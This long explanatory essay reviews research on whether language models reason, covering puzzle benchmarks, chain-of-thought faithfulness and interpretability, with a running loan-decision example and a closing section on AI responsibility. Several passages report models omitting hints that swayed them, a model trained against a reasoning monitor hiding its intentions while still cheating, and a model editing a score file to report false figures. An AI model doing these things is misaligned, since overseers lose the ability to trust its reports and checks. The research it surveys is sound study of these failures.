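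A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit data for more than one reason, so the fit doesn't prove the mechanism is right. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked once the prompt made the model follow a single method, so Raju and Netrapalli suspect Gemini had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

Whether any of this counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined. Utsho and colleagues define it as producing a sequence in which every step is valid, so a single mistake disqualifies the whole sequence, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference allows for many mistakes. A person reciting 1,023 moves from memory would probably make a mistake, and we wouldn't conclude from it that they didn't understand the puzzle.

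### Telling a slip from a missing ability

Repeating a step can show which kind of mistake a model has made. If the errors are random, most attempts will be right, and choosing the most common answer will correct the rest. If the model lacks something it needs for that step, it will keep making the same mistake.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system using voting solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The software prompted the model for one move at a time, threw out suspicious-looking responses, and repeated each prompt until one answer led by a set number of votes. If each answer is right 99% of the time and the winner must lead by four votes, a wrong move wins only about once in 96 million moves, even if all the wrong answers agree. The chance of a perfect run is then about 99%, compared with effectively zero without voting.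 The method relies on software to divide up the task, so the success belongs to the whole system and not to the model alone.

Voting didn't work nearly as well on Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy in the prompt and asked for single moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was low at every step. In Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but in the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few steps. The wrong answer wins the vote on those steps, so adding more votes can't fix them.

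These errors were blind spots rather than random slips, but they didn't reflect a general inability to play the game. Different models had trouble with different steps, so the steps were not especially hard in themselves. Asking for the next eight moves instead of one also improved accuracy on the worst steps, apparently because a bad move caused problems that the model could then detect. When asked for eight moves at a time, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 checkers on each side, whereas asking for isolated moves had failed beyond 11. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting, which may have made the blind spots worse.

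### Tests of newer models

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Bubeck gave no new puzzle results to support this and said it would be interesting to revisit the old ones.

GPT-5, released before the change Bubeck describes, still showed the pattern. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on logic puzzles at four levels of difficulty. On nine types of puzzle, it solved none of the five hardest examples. It also sometimes wrote less when the puzzles were harder. On Galaxies, it averaged about 21,000 tokens at the easy level and 5,400 at the hard level. With only five examples per level, some results are erratic. On Solo, GPT-5 failed all five easy examples and solved all five normal ones, which looks more like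 a problem with the test or the format than a lack of ability.

The best evidence on a more recent model comes from *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026), a test in which the solver has to run experiments to uncover something hidden, such as a counterfeit coin or a fault in a circuit. A program creates each problem, so the answers can't be looked up. Lorup also tried to rule out shortcuts by including a level only if a program that tracks every remaining possibility solves at least 75% of its problems and the best strategy that skips the deduction solves at most 25%.

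GPT-6.1 Sol solved 85% of the problems in the harder tier. It solved 8 of the 14 longest problems, which have eight or more stages that build on one another, and the program solved 13. Long chains are still harder for models than short ones, but the model's accuracy on them was far above zero.

The same test shows that a limit on output can easily be mistaken for a limit on reasoning. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 32 of 84 problems with its default settings and a limit of 16,384 tokens per response. At maximum effort, with a limit of 393,216 tokens, it solved 57.

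A model can't score high here by recalling the answers, and a high score is strong evidence that it isn't using the shortcuts Lorup tried. It could still be using a shortcut that nobody thought of. But to do well across 15 kinds of problem, a model has to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, which is close to what most people mean by reasoning.

### Proofs that nobody could have memorised

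New mathematics is better evidence of reasoning than exam scores or rediscoveries, because a model can't have memorised it. Quanta Magazine mentions a project in which Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems, though only the improved solutions rule out memorisation.

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model solved it in a single attempt. According to Bubeck, the model did not use Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People chose the problem and judged the result, but the model searched for the solution in its own written reasoning. OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of that reasoning, which two experts prepared with the help of another OpenAI model, so outsiders can't see how many false starts the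 first model made.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast method exists. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new. Of the three results, this is the most direct evidence against the idea that models only recombine familiar methods. OpenAI also released a version in the proof-checking language Lean, which confirms that the proof is correct but doesn't show how much people steered the search or whether Lean was used in it.

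The human part is clearer for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So an expert supplied at least some of the direction. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, later confirmed a 76,000-line version.

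Lean very probably helped during the writing as well as afterwards. At one error in every 10,000 lines, 17 million unchecked lines would contain about 1,700 errors. A checker that catches each error as it happens removes the problem that caused the failures on the ten-disk puzzles. The same kind of system can therefore prove a famous theorem yet fail a disk puzzle, because Apple's test allowed no checker and counted a single error as failure.

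In such cases, Lean only checks whether each step is valid, and most valid steps don't lead to a proof. If a proof needed 100 steps and there were 50 valid options at each one, there would be about 10¹⁷⁰ possible sequences. A model that finds a proof must therefore be very good at choosing steps that lead towards it. This is hard to square with the sceptical view that the checker does the reasoning and the model only guesses. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI planning specialist, describes models in a similar way to the sceptics, as stitching together plausible steps that something else can then verify. The unit distance proof is even harder to explain this way, since no checker was involved.

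These successes don't show how the models choose their steps. They also don't show how often the models fail, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they tried without success. A single new proof shows that a system can sometimes do such work, but people need a failure rate to judge how far they can rely on it.

### Failures that persist, and the loan file

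Many decisions about people don't have exact answers, as puzzles and proofs do. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys a much wider range of mistakes than those on puzzles and proofs, and sorts them into three types. Fundamental failures come from a model's design or training and affect many tasks. Other failures are limited to one area, such as working out what another person believes. Robustness failures appear when a small change to a question, such as different wording, changes the answer.

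Several of the survey's examples would matter in a bank. Earlier information can interfere with a model's use of later updates, so a corrected income figure might not fully replace the original. Models can also give too much weight to whatever comes first, or answer differently when the same facts appear in a different order. Their moral judgements can change when someone rephrases the question. Some of this evidence comes from models as old as GPT-4, and the survey doesn't measure how often current models make each mistake, so it is useful for choosing what to test but a poor guide to how the latest models will score.

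The applicant whom the bank wrongly refused is in the same position whether the model lacked an ability or had it and made a mistake. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". The bank, however, needs to know which happened, because the two faults need different remedies.

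The bank could run the same file ten times. If the model recommends refusal twice and approval eight times, the refusals are probably random errors, and taking the majority answer would remove most of them. If it recommends refusal every time because it treats seasonal work as unstable income, taking the majority answer will repeat the mistake. An officer who saw ten identical recommendations might feel more confident in them. To find that kind of error, the bank has to compare the model's answers with something outside the model, such as the records of seasonal workers who repaid their loans.

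## Do the written steps or the inner workings show that a model reasons?

A model's answers, right or wrong, don't show how it reached them. Researchers have looked for better evidence in the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers and in the numbers that the network computes along the way. The text is easy to read but may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. The numbers produced the answer, but they are unlabeled, and researchers can interpret only some of them.

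### Planting a hint

Researchers can check a model's explanation of its answer only if they know the real cause, so they often supply one. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint is very probably the cause. They then check whether the written reasoning gives the hint as a reason for the answer.

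Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the test's design and repeats it on other models. The questions ranged from general academic subjects to graduate-level science. The test used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern and improperly obtained information. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detail was not evidence that an explanation was accurate.

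Young gave 498 questions to 12 models whose parameters are public, once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. Depending on the model, they acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had swayed them. A model's training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on how the responses are marked. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

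Most users see only the final answer, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed that answer.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning mentions it | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Written reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

When the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time. The comparison relies on keywords, so it also counts reasoning that mentions the hint but not its influence on the answer. Even so, someone who reads only the answer misses most of what the reasoning reveals.

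Hints are an unusual kind of influence because a model that has been given an answer doesn't need to reason and can write almost anything before repeating it. The tests show that written reasoning can omit a decisive cause, but not how often this happens when the model has to work out the answer itself.

### Altering the steps

Another test is to change the written reasoning and see how this affects the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this one step at a time on mathematics problems. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, cut the reasoning off there and made the model answer immediately. They then measured how much the change affected the model's confidence in its original answer.

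A step that repeats earlier work may look useless only because the earlier work is enough. The researchers therefore made the comparison a second time, after changing the numbers in all the earlier steps as well. A step's score is the average of the two effects:

score = ½ (|a₁ − a₀| + |b₁ − b₀|)

Here, when the earlier steps are intact, a₁ is the model's confidence with the step intact and a₀ is its confidence with the step altered. The values b₁ and b₀ are the same measurements when the earlier steps are altered. If altering a step lowers confidence from 95% to 94% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 20% when they are altered, the step's score is ½ (0.01 + 0.20), or 0.105.

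Many steps scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering them changed the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average. On a set of competition problems, such steps made up nearly 60% of the written reasoning of Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some looked like careful checking. In one example, a model wrote a correct check of its work, but when the researchers had corrupted the earlier numbers, it did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

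Other steps mattered a great deal. Removing the lowest-scoring half left accuracy largely intact, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it. Useful and useless steps were mixed in the same passage and couldn't be reliably told apart by their wording.

The score probably underestimates the importance of some early steps. If the model can't yet give the right answer after an early step, its confidence in that answer will be low whether or not the step is intact, even if later steps build on it. Later steps did score higher on average, which fits this explanation. The deletion test is also inconclusive, because the remaining steps may already contain the results of the deleted ones.

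### Dots in place of words

Meaningless text in place of written steps can still help a model answer correctly, so the benefit of those steps doesn't come only from their meaning. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) review the evidence in *Reading Between the Dots*. In 2023, commercial models gained nothing when researchers replaced their written reasoning with dots. In 2024, small networks learned to use dots after special training. Recent leading models benefit from meaningless text without such training. With 300 counting numbers between question and answer, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts rose from 18% to 34%.

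In July 2026 Brauer and colleagues reported what happens inside two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, when they have to answer immediately after a row of dots, numbers or letters placed after the question. On short systems of equations, this filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. It helped much less when the models had to add two factual numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Filler placed before the question didn't help. Each dot after the question gives the network one more position at which to process the question before answering.

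The researchers then used a tool to convert the numbers the network computed at those positions into the tokens they most resemble. In the tungsten and carbon question, the intermediate values are 74 and 6, and the answer is 80. On questions of this kind, the first value typically appeared over the early dots, the second over later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When a model got the sum wrong, both values were usually still present and the sum was missing.

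To test whether the answer depended on these values, the researchers copied the network's stored numbers at the dots from one question into another. Each question had the form "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", but with a different fact. With 100 dots, the model gave the answer to the question the numbers came from in 13% of cases. More often, that answer only moved up the model's ranking, typically from about 96th place to 11th. So the model did part of the computation at the dots, but it also used the question itself.

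A model can therefore take several steps without writing any of them down, but the steps it does write may still help produce the answer. When DeepSeek V3 solved the same equations in words, each intermediate value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it. When it wrote dots instead, the values were spread across the whole row of dots, a pattern closer to the one found when the model answers immediately.

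### The case for ignoring what the steps say

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue from evidence of this kind that people should not treat written reasoning as showing how a model reached its answer. They accept that the extra tokens improve accuracy, but deny that the improvement has to come from what the tokens mean to a reader.

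Their main evidence comes from mazes, because a program can check a maze solver's work exactly. They trained networks on mazes, each paired with the path through it and a record of how A*, a standard search method, had found that path. The networks learned to write a search record and then a path. Whether the record was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct.

They then trained other networks on swapped records, pairing each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. These networks found correct paths at least as often as the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the networks needed a consistent pattern to fit, and that it mattered little whether the pattern made sense.

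Further reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths improved the paths without necessarily making the records more valid. A longer record did not reliably indicate more effort either. Networks trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long records when given a space with no walls, and still failed to cross it. In a separate question-answering experiment, language models trained on right answers with wrong intermediate steps outperformed models trained on right answers with right steps.

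Kambhampati explains such results by his hypothesis of approximate retrieval. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, he compared the written steps to words that people mumble to jog their memory. They make it more likely that something useful will come to the surface, and it barely matters what they are. The position paper puts a related idea in mathematical form. For a task T, there may be some additional text A such that

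P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

Training teaches the model to produce an A that helps, but the formula does not require A to be an argument or even to consist of words.

The swapped records prove that a network can learn to write irrelevant steps and still give good answers, but not that DeepSeek-R1 does so, since nobody trained it on steps taken from other problems. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that the steps need not mean what they seem to mean. The retrieval hypothesis makes a stronger claim, which is hard to reconcile with Brauer and colleagues' equations. Those equations used numbers made up for each question, so the model had no stored answer to retrieve. It still computed the right intermediate values, and its answer depended on them.

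### When the steps have to carry the work

Writing out steps helps models most on tasks where one would expect reasoning to matter. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 20 sets of test questions in which step-by-step prompts greatly improved results in mathematics and symbolic logic, but elsewhere helped little or even made results worse.

The design of the network explains part of this. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, each of which can build on the one before, so it can take only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back in at the first layer and continue. Dots can't pass on a result, because they are the same whatever the model has computed. On a problem that needs more steps in sequence than the layers allow, the written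 text must therefore carry part of the computation.

A model's written steps can help produce its answer and still explain it poorly. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the solver can read the board, think, and add one word. Only the words on the board survive, so the solution depends on them. But the solver might do several calculations before writing one result, or use a private code, so a visitor reading the board could easily misunderstand it.

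They make the same point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. To get the next number, a program multiplies the first by the last, the second by the second-to-last and so on, then adds the products:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

The program needs all five earlier numbers to produce 42, but a reader can't tell from a list of them how it got there. The program could also store every number with 10 added and subtract the 10 before using it. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and the program would still produce 42.

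Researchers can test whether a model uses its written steps to get its answer. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on long multiplication. For 47 × 36, a model writes 282 and 1,410, then adds them to get 1,692. If the researchers change 282 to 285, a model that is adding the written numbers will write 1,695. If it still writes 1,692, it got the answer some other way.

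Hong and colleagues used such tests to train a probe, a small program that estimates from a model's internal numbers whether it is adding the written numbers or getting its answer another way. By this estimate, Qwen3-8B added the written numbers about 66% of the time, Gemma2-9B about 60% and Llama3.1-8B about 38%. In nearly a quarter of cases, Qwen wrote out a correct sum but took its answer from somewhere else.

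The models did worse on questions that join two facts, such as who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse. In 32% to 54% of cases, a model wrote down a linking fact that the probe could not find inside the model. These figures are approximate because the probes were right only 83% to 91% of the time on test cases. Even so, neither simple view holds, because the written steps sometimes produce the answer and sometimes accompany an answer the model reached another way.

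### Training that hides the evidence

Developers can make written reasoning more faithful. When Hong and colleagues rewarded models for writing reasoning that matched what the probe found, the match improved. On questions with planted hints, the models changed only what they reported, but on multiplication they changed how they computed the answer and began to follow the steps they wrote.

Training can also make the written steps a less reliable record of how a model reached its answer. Brauer and colleagues mention earlier research in which heavy training against a program that monitored the reasoning taught a model to hide its intentions. The model still cheated, but it wrote reasoning that the monitor accepted. Training that rewards only results can leave the written steps incomplete too. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints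 more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Brauer and colleagues also cite the counterargument that monitoring works best when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its steps, because a model that needs the text struggles to keep incriminating steps out of it. Both claims can be true, since a model can easily leave out a hint that it used in passing but would find it much harder to leave out a long calculation that it can't do without writing it down.

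### Swapping a spider for an ant

The inner workings offer a more direct test. A model that completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" may have taken two steps, from webs to a spider and from the spider to its legs, or it may have learned a direct link between webs, legs and the number 8. If it took the two steps, replacing its internal representation of a spider with one of an animal that has a different number of legs should change the answer.

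In July 2026 Anthropic published such an experiment in Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. To find the spider, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each of a set of outputs changes when each input changes slightly. Let h be the list of numbers at a middle layer and z the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The tool uses the average

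J = E[∂z/∂h]

taken over a thousand sample texts. Multiplying h by J gives an estimate of what the middle layer is disposed to make the model write, now or later, and the model's usual final step converts this into a ranked list of tokens. The averaging matters because it picks out what the model *could* talk about in many contexts, which is often different from the next word it will write.

For the web question, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then measured the strength of the patterns for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values and changed nothing else. The remaining layers then produced the answer "6".

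The swap shows that the answer depended on "spider". Without the swap, seeing the word in the lens would have been weak evidence, because it could have been a by-product with no effect on the answer. The pattern for "ant" might already have contained a trace of "6", so the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the animal took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the number, which suggests that the network used the animal to look up the number.

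On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the failed trials, the model might have reached its answer in another way, or the lens might simply have missed part of the pattern. The lens handles only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it works poorly for small numbers.

Longer chains of unwritten steps also appeared. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 wrote only 49, but the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model and asked different questions about the country. The model gave the Chinese capital, language, continent and currency, so four different lookups used the same internal item. Across a wider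 range of subjects, the same kind of swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

### What a model loses without its workspace

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the patterns found by the lens work like a global workspace. In neuroscience, this is a shared space where the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once. The patterns accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the models' internal activity.

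To see what the patterns did, the researchers removed the ten strongest at every token across a band of layers. Sonnet 4.5 judged sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. But with the heaviest removal, its accuracy on questions that require combining two facts fell to almost zero. Its scores on translation and summarising dropped well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

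Another experiment shows the division within a single task. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace. When questioned, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently held information about the language in more than one form and used the workspace only when it had to name the language or draw a further conclusion from it.

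This experiment is equally hard to reconcile with the view that models only match patterns and the view that they reason about everything they write. It counts against the second view because most fluent text seems to need no workspace. Removing the workspace also did less damage to school mathematics when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps held what the workspace would otherwise have had to hold, which is further evidence that written steps can help a model reach its answer.

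In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory of the brain, call the finding a landmark because it gives their theory a mechanism that researchers can test. They find it most interesting that the workspace emerged in training, without anyone designing it. They also note that the brain keeps information in its workspace by sending signals round in loops, while a language model passes signals through its layers once for each token. They add that the model has no body and that a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its parameters. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged drafts and proposals with the Anthropic team, which ran some of the tests they suggested, so the commentary isn't wholly independent. Anthropic says that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the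 findings on a model with public parameters.

The swaps establish that some answers depend on an intermediate conclusion the model never wrote down. Most accounts of inference require something like this, although Boghossian would still ask whether the model takes one fact to support the next. Anthropic says the experiments don't show whether Claude has experiences.

### Two known facts that fail to combine

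A model may learn two facts and still be unable to combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues explained one way this happens. They trained a small eight-layer network from scratch on artificial facts, so they knew exactly what was in its training data.

Suppose the network learns that Ann works for Acme and that Acme banks with Northern, and someone asks it which bank Ann's employer uses. In training, the network learned all the individual facts and practised joining some of them. It could answer a new question if the second fact, here that Acme banks with Northern, had already served as a second step in training, but its accuracy stayed near chance if it had met that fact only on its own, however long the training went on.

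The researchers traced the failure to how the layers divide the work. When the network answers a question about one fact, the lower layers look up the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. In the question about Ann, the lower layers correctly find Acme. The upper layers then have to look up Acme's bank, but for that fact they have learned only to pass on an answer the lower layers have already found.

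Zhang, Wang and colleagues largely solved the problem by running the same layers twice, so that the layers that had found Acme could also look up its bank. Writing down the middle fact should help for a similar reason. Once the model has written "Acme", it only has to look up one more fact to name the bank.

The experiment shows precisely what it can mean for a network to learn answers without learning a general rule. This network could join facts, but only those that training had prepared it to use in that position. Large language models have far more varied training, so their limits may differ, but they also take shortcuts. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which accuracy on two-fact questions fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers excluded questions that models could answer by direct association. A correct answer to a two-step question is therefore weak evidence that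 the model took two steps, unless someone has examined its inner workings or ruled out the shortcut.

### What "unstable income" may leave out

The loan model could have taken steps that appear nowhere in its text. It might have gone from the payment dates to seasonal work and then to a high risk of default, or from the applicant's address to a poor district and then to a refusal. Either way, the bank officer would read the same two words. Anthropic found a real gap between a model's text and its inner workings when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the file that held the score, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false figures.

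A vendor that controls the model's parameters could use a similar tool to look for hidden steps, and could swap "seasonal" for "salaried" to see whether the recommendation changed. The bank usually can't do this because it has only the text, so if it finds no reasoning there, it can't conclude that none took place.

The stated reason may also be false. A model could write "unstable income" because the phrase is common in refusal letters, even if something else decided the case. Dehaene and Naccache note that when earlier researchers asked a language model how it had added two numbers, its explanation had little to do with the process they found inside it. People also give false explanations, and Dehaene and Naccache cite experiments in which volunteers invent reasons for choices they never made.

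The bank can test the stated reason without looking inside the model, by reversing the hint experiment. It can edit the file to give the applicant a steady monthly income and leave the rest unchanged. If the model still recommends refusal and still writes "unstable income", the reason is false. The bank can also change only the address in the original file. If the model then recommends approval, the address influenced the recommendation and the explanation left it out. Each version needs several runs because the recommendation may vary by chance.

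Knowing whether the stated reason is true wouldn't tell the officer whether the model had reasoned. The model could have reasoned and still given a false reason, just as a person who hides a motive may have thought the matter through. It could also have merely associated gaps in income with refusals and reported that association correctly. The officer has to judge separately whether the refusal is justified. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend this separate judgment and report an experiment in which people who saw a model's reasoning became more likely to accept its wrong answers.

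The bank should also ask the vendor how it trained the explanations. A vendor worried about discrimination might penalise the model whenever its written reasoning mentions an address. Training against a monitor has taught a model to hide its intentions, so the loan model might stop mentioning addresses but keep using them.

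## Can a system that reasons be blamed, and if not, is anyone to blame?

Even if further tests showed that the loan model reasoned its way to refusing the applicant, that would not be enough to show that the model deserved blame, because reasoning is at most one of the things blame requires. If the model is not to blame, it does not follow that a person is, since people also have to meet certain conditions to be blamed fairly.

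### Control, knowledge and responsiveness to reasons

Philosophers still use two conditions for blaming someone that go back to Aristotle. As Coeckelbergh summarises them, the action must originate in the person who does it, and that person must not be ignorant of what they are doing. A driver lacks control when a passenger grabs the wheel, and a nurse lacks knowledge when they inject the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is reasonable, so a nurse who never read the label would still be at fault.

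In their influential book *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people have the control that responsibility requires if they act from a process that responds to reasons. Through that process, they must recognise a coherent range of reasons, including moral ones, and there must be some possible situation in which they would act differently because they had good reason to. A loan officer who refuses an application out of spite, but would have granted it to avoid being sacked, meets this standard, while someone acting on an irresistible compulsion does not. The process must also be the person's own, which requires them to see themselves as the source of what they do and as a fair target for praise and blame.

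A language model might satisfy the first part of this account. The matched chats about the fishing boat would test whether the loan model responds to good reasons about repayment, and similar chats could test it on moral reasons, such as the unfairness of judging people by their address. The ownership part is harder to test. A model can easily write "I take responsibility", so the statement is weak evidence that it sees itself as the source of what it does.

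Even on this account, responsibility depends on being able to respond to reasons, not on doing so every time. A driver who pulls out without thinking to check the mirror may not have reasoned at all, but still deserves blame because a competent driver could have thought to check.

### Agents who reason but do not deserve blame

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, and compares such weapons to child soldiers. Children can make plans and choose between targets, and are far more autonomous than any robot was at the time. But Sparrow argues that it is not appropriate to punish them, because they cannot understand the full moral significance of what they do or how the punishment relates to the crime. So an agent can reason its way to a terrible act without being fully responsible for it.

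The child soldier is exempt from blame because of the kind of agent a child is, whereas the nurse with the mislabelled bottle is only excused for a particular act. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) applies this distinction to AI, drawing on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who explained responsibility through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. We take a more detached, "objective" attitude towards those who are exempt and treat their behaviour as something to manage. The paper concludes that this is the appropriate attitude towards AI systems.

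The forum essay *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* helps explain why people find that attitude hard to maintain. A statement such as "the model wants to avoid the filter" is useful because it predicts what the model will do. But it also suggests that there is someone who wants this and could be held responsible for it, even though the prediction would be just as accurate if there were no one. A reply to the essay defends such language as a metaphor that nobody takes literally, like the legs of a table.

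### What blame asks of its target

When we blame someone, we normally assume that they are still there to hear the complaint and can answer it, make amends and bear a penalty. Each of these assumptions is hard to apply to the loan model.

It is not even clear what the bank would be blaming. The same parameters may be running in thousands of copies at once, and the run that produced "unstable income" ended when the officer closed the file. If the bank switches to a newer model next month, the old one may never run again. An agent that keeps records of its past decisions would be a better candidate for blame, because someone could at least direct the complaint to something that still had the decision on file.

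The model could produce an answer to the complaint, true or false, but nothing it writes commits its next run to anything. A person who defends a decision is committed to that defence, and others can hold it against them later. The model can also draft an apology, but only the bank can make amends by granting the loan or paying for the applicant's losses.

Sparrow suggests that people could penalize a robot with projects of its own by docking its wages, or by confining, damaging or destroying it. On Sparrow's view, this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that would make us feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a robot would be a moral person, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives.

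The demand for suffering depends on a particular theory of punishment. Someone who thinks penalties exist only to improve behaviour could say that developers already penalise models by giving bad behaviour low scores in training. But adjusting a faulty thermostat also improves its behaviour, and nobody calls that blame. For retraining to be more than repair, the model would have to change because it understood the criticism, so this view also depends on whether models can respond to moral reasons.

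### Four proposals about machines

Some philosophers think machines can have a moral status that falls short of full responsibility. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders counted a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which it does so. They called such an agent a moral agent if it can cause good or harm. They held it accountable but not responsible, because it need not have intentions or feelings. People could respond to a harmful agent by modifying, isolating or deleting it.

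"Accountable" here means only that the agent is the source of the harm, whereas the word usually means more, including a duty to explain oneself. The proposal lets people say that the model made a bad decision and needs fixing, which is useful, but it doesn't give the applicant anyone to blame.

A more ambitious proposal compares AI systems to corporations. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), reports that the philosopher Christian List thinks some AI systems could bear a form of moral and legal responsibility because they resemble group agents. List and Philip Pettit had earlier argued that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options in moral terms, and controls which option it takes. A company can meet these conditions through its board, policies and records, although no single brain does its thinking.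 List thinks software might meet them too.

If List is right, a responsible agent doesn't have to be human, and AI systems that reason well about morality would be stronger candidates than those that don't. But a company also has property to pay with, officers who can apologise, and a legal existence that outlasts its staff. A loan model has none of these unless people arrange them. Coeckelbergh adds that a company's responsibility can still be traced to human beings, which may not be true of a machine's.

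The computer scientist Joanna Bryson opposes such arrangements. In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Bryson and two legal scholars argued that the law could recognise artificial persons but should not, partly because people would use them to avoid responsibility. Danaher describes the same fear, that autonomous machines will help people to shirk their duties and avoid compensating those they harm.

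*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) agrees with Bryson that societies choose whether to confer personhood, but argues that it is sometimes worth conferring on machines. It describes personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant separately. For example, a society might let an AI system make contracts and face sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

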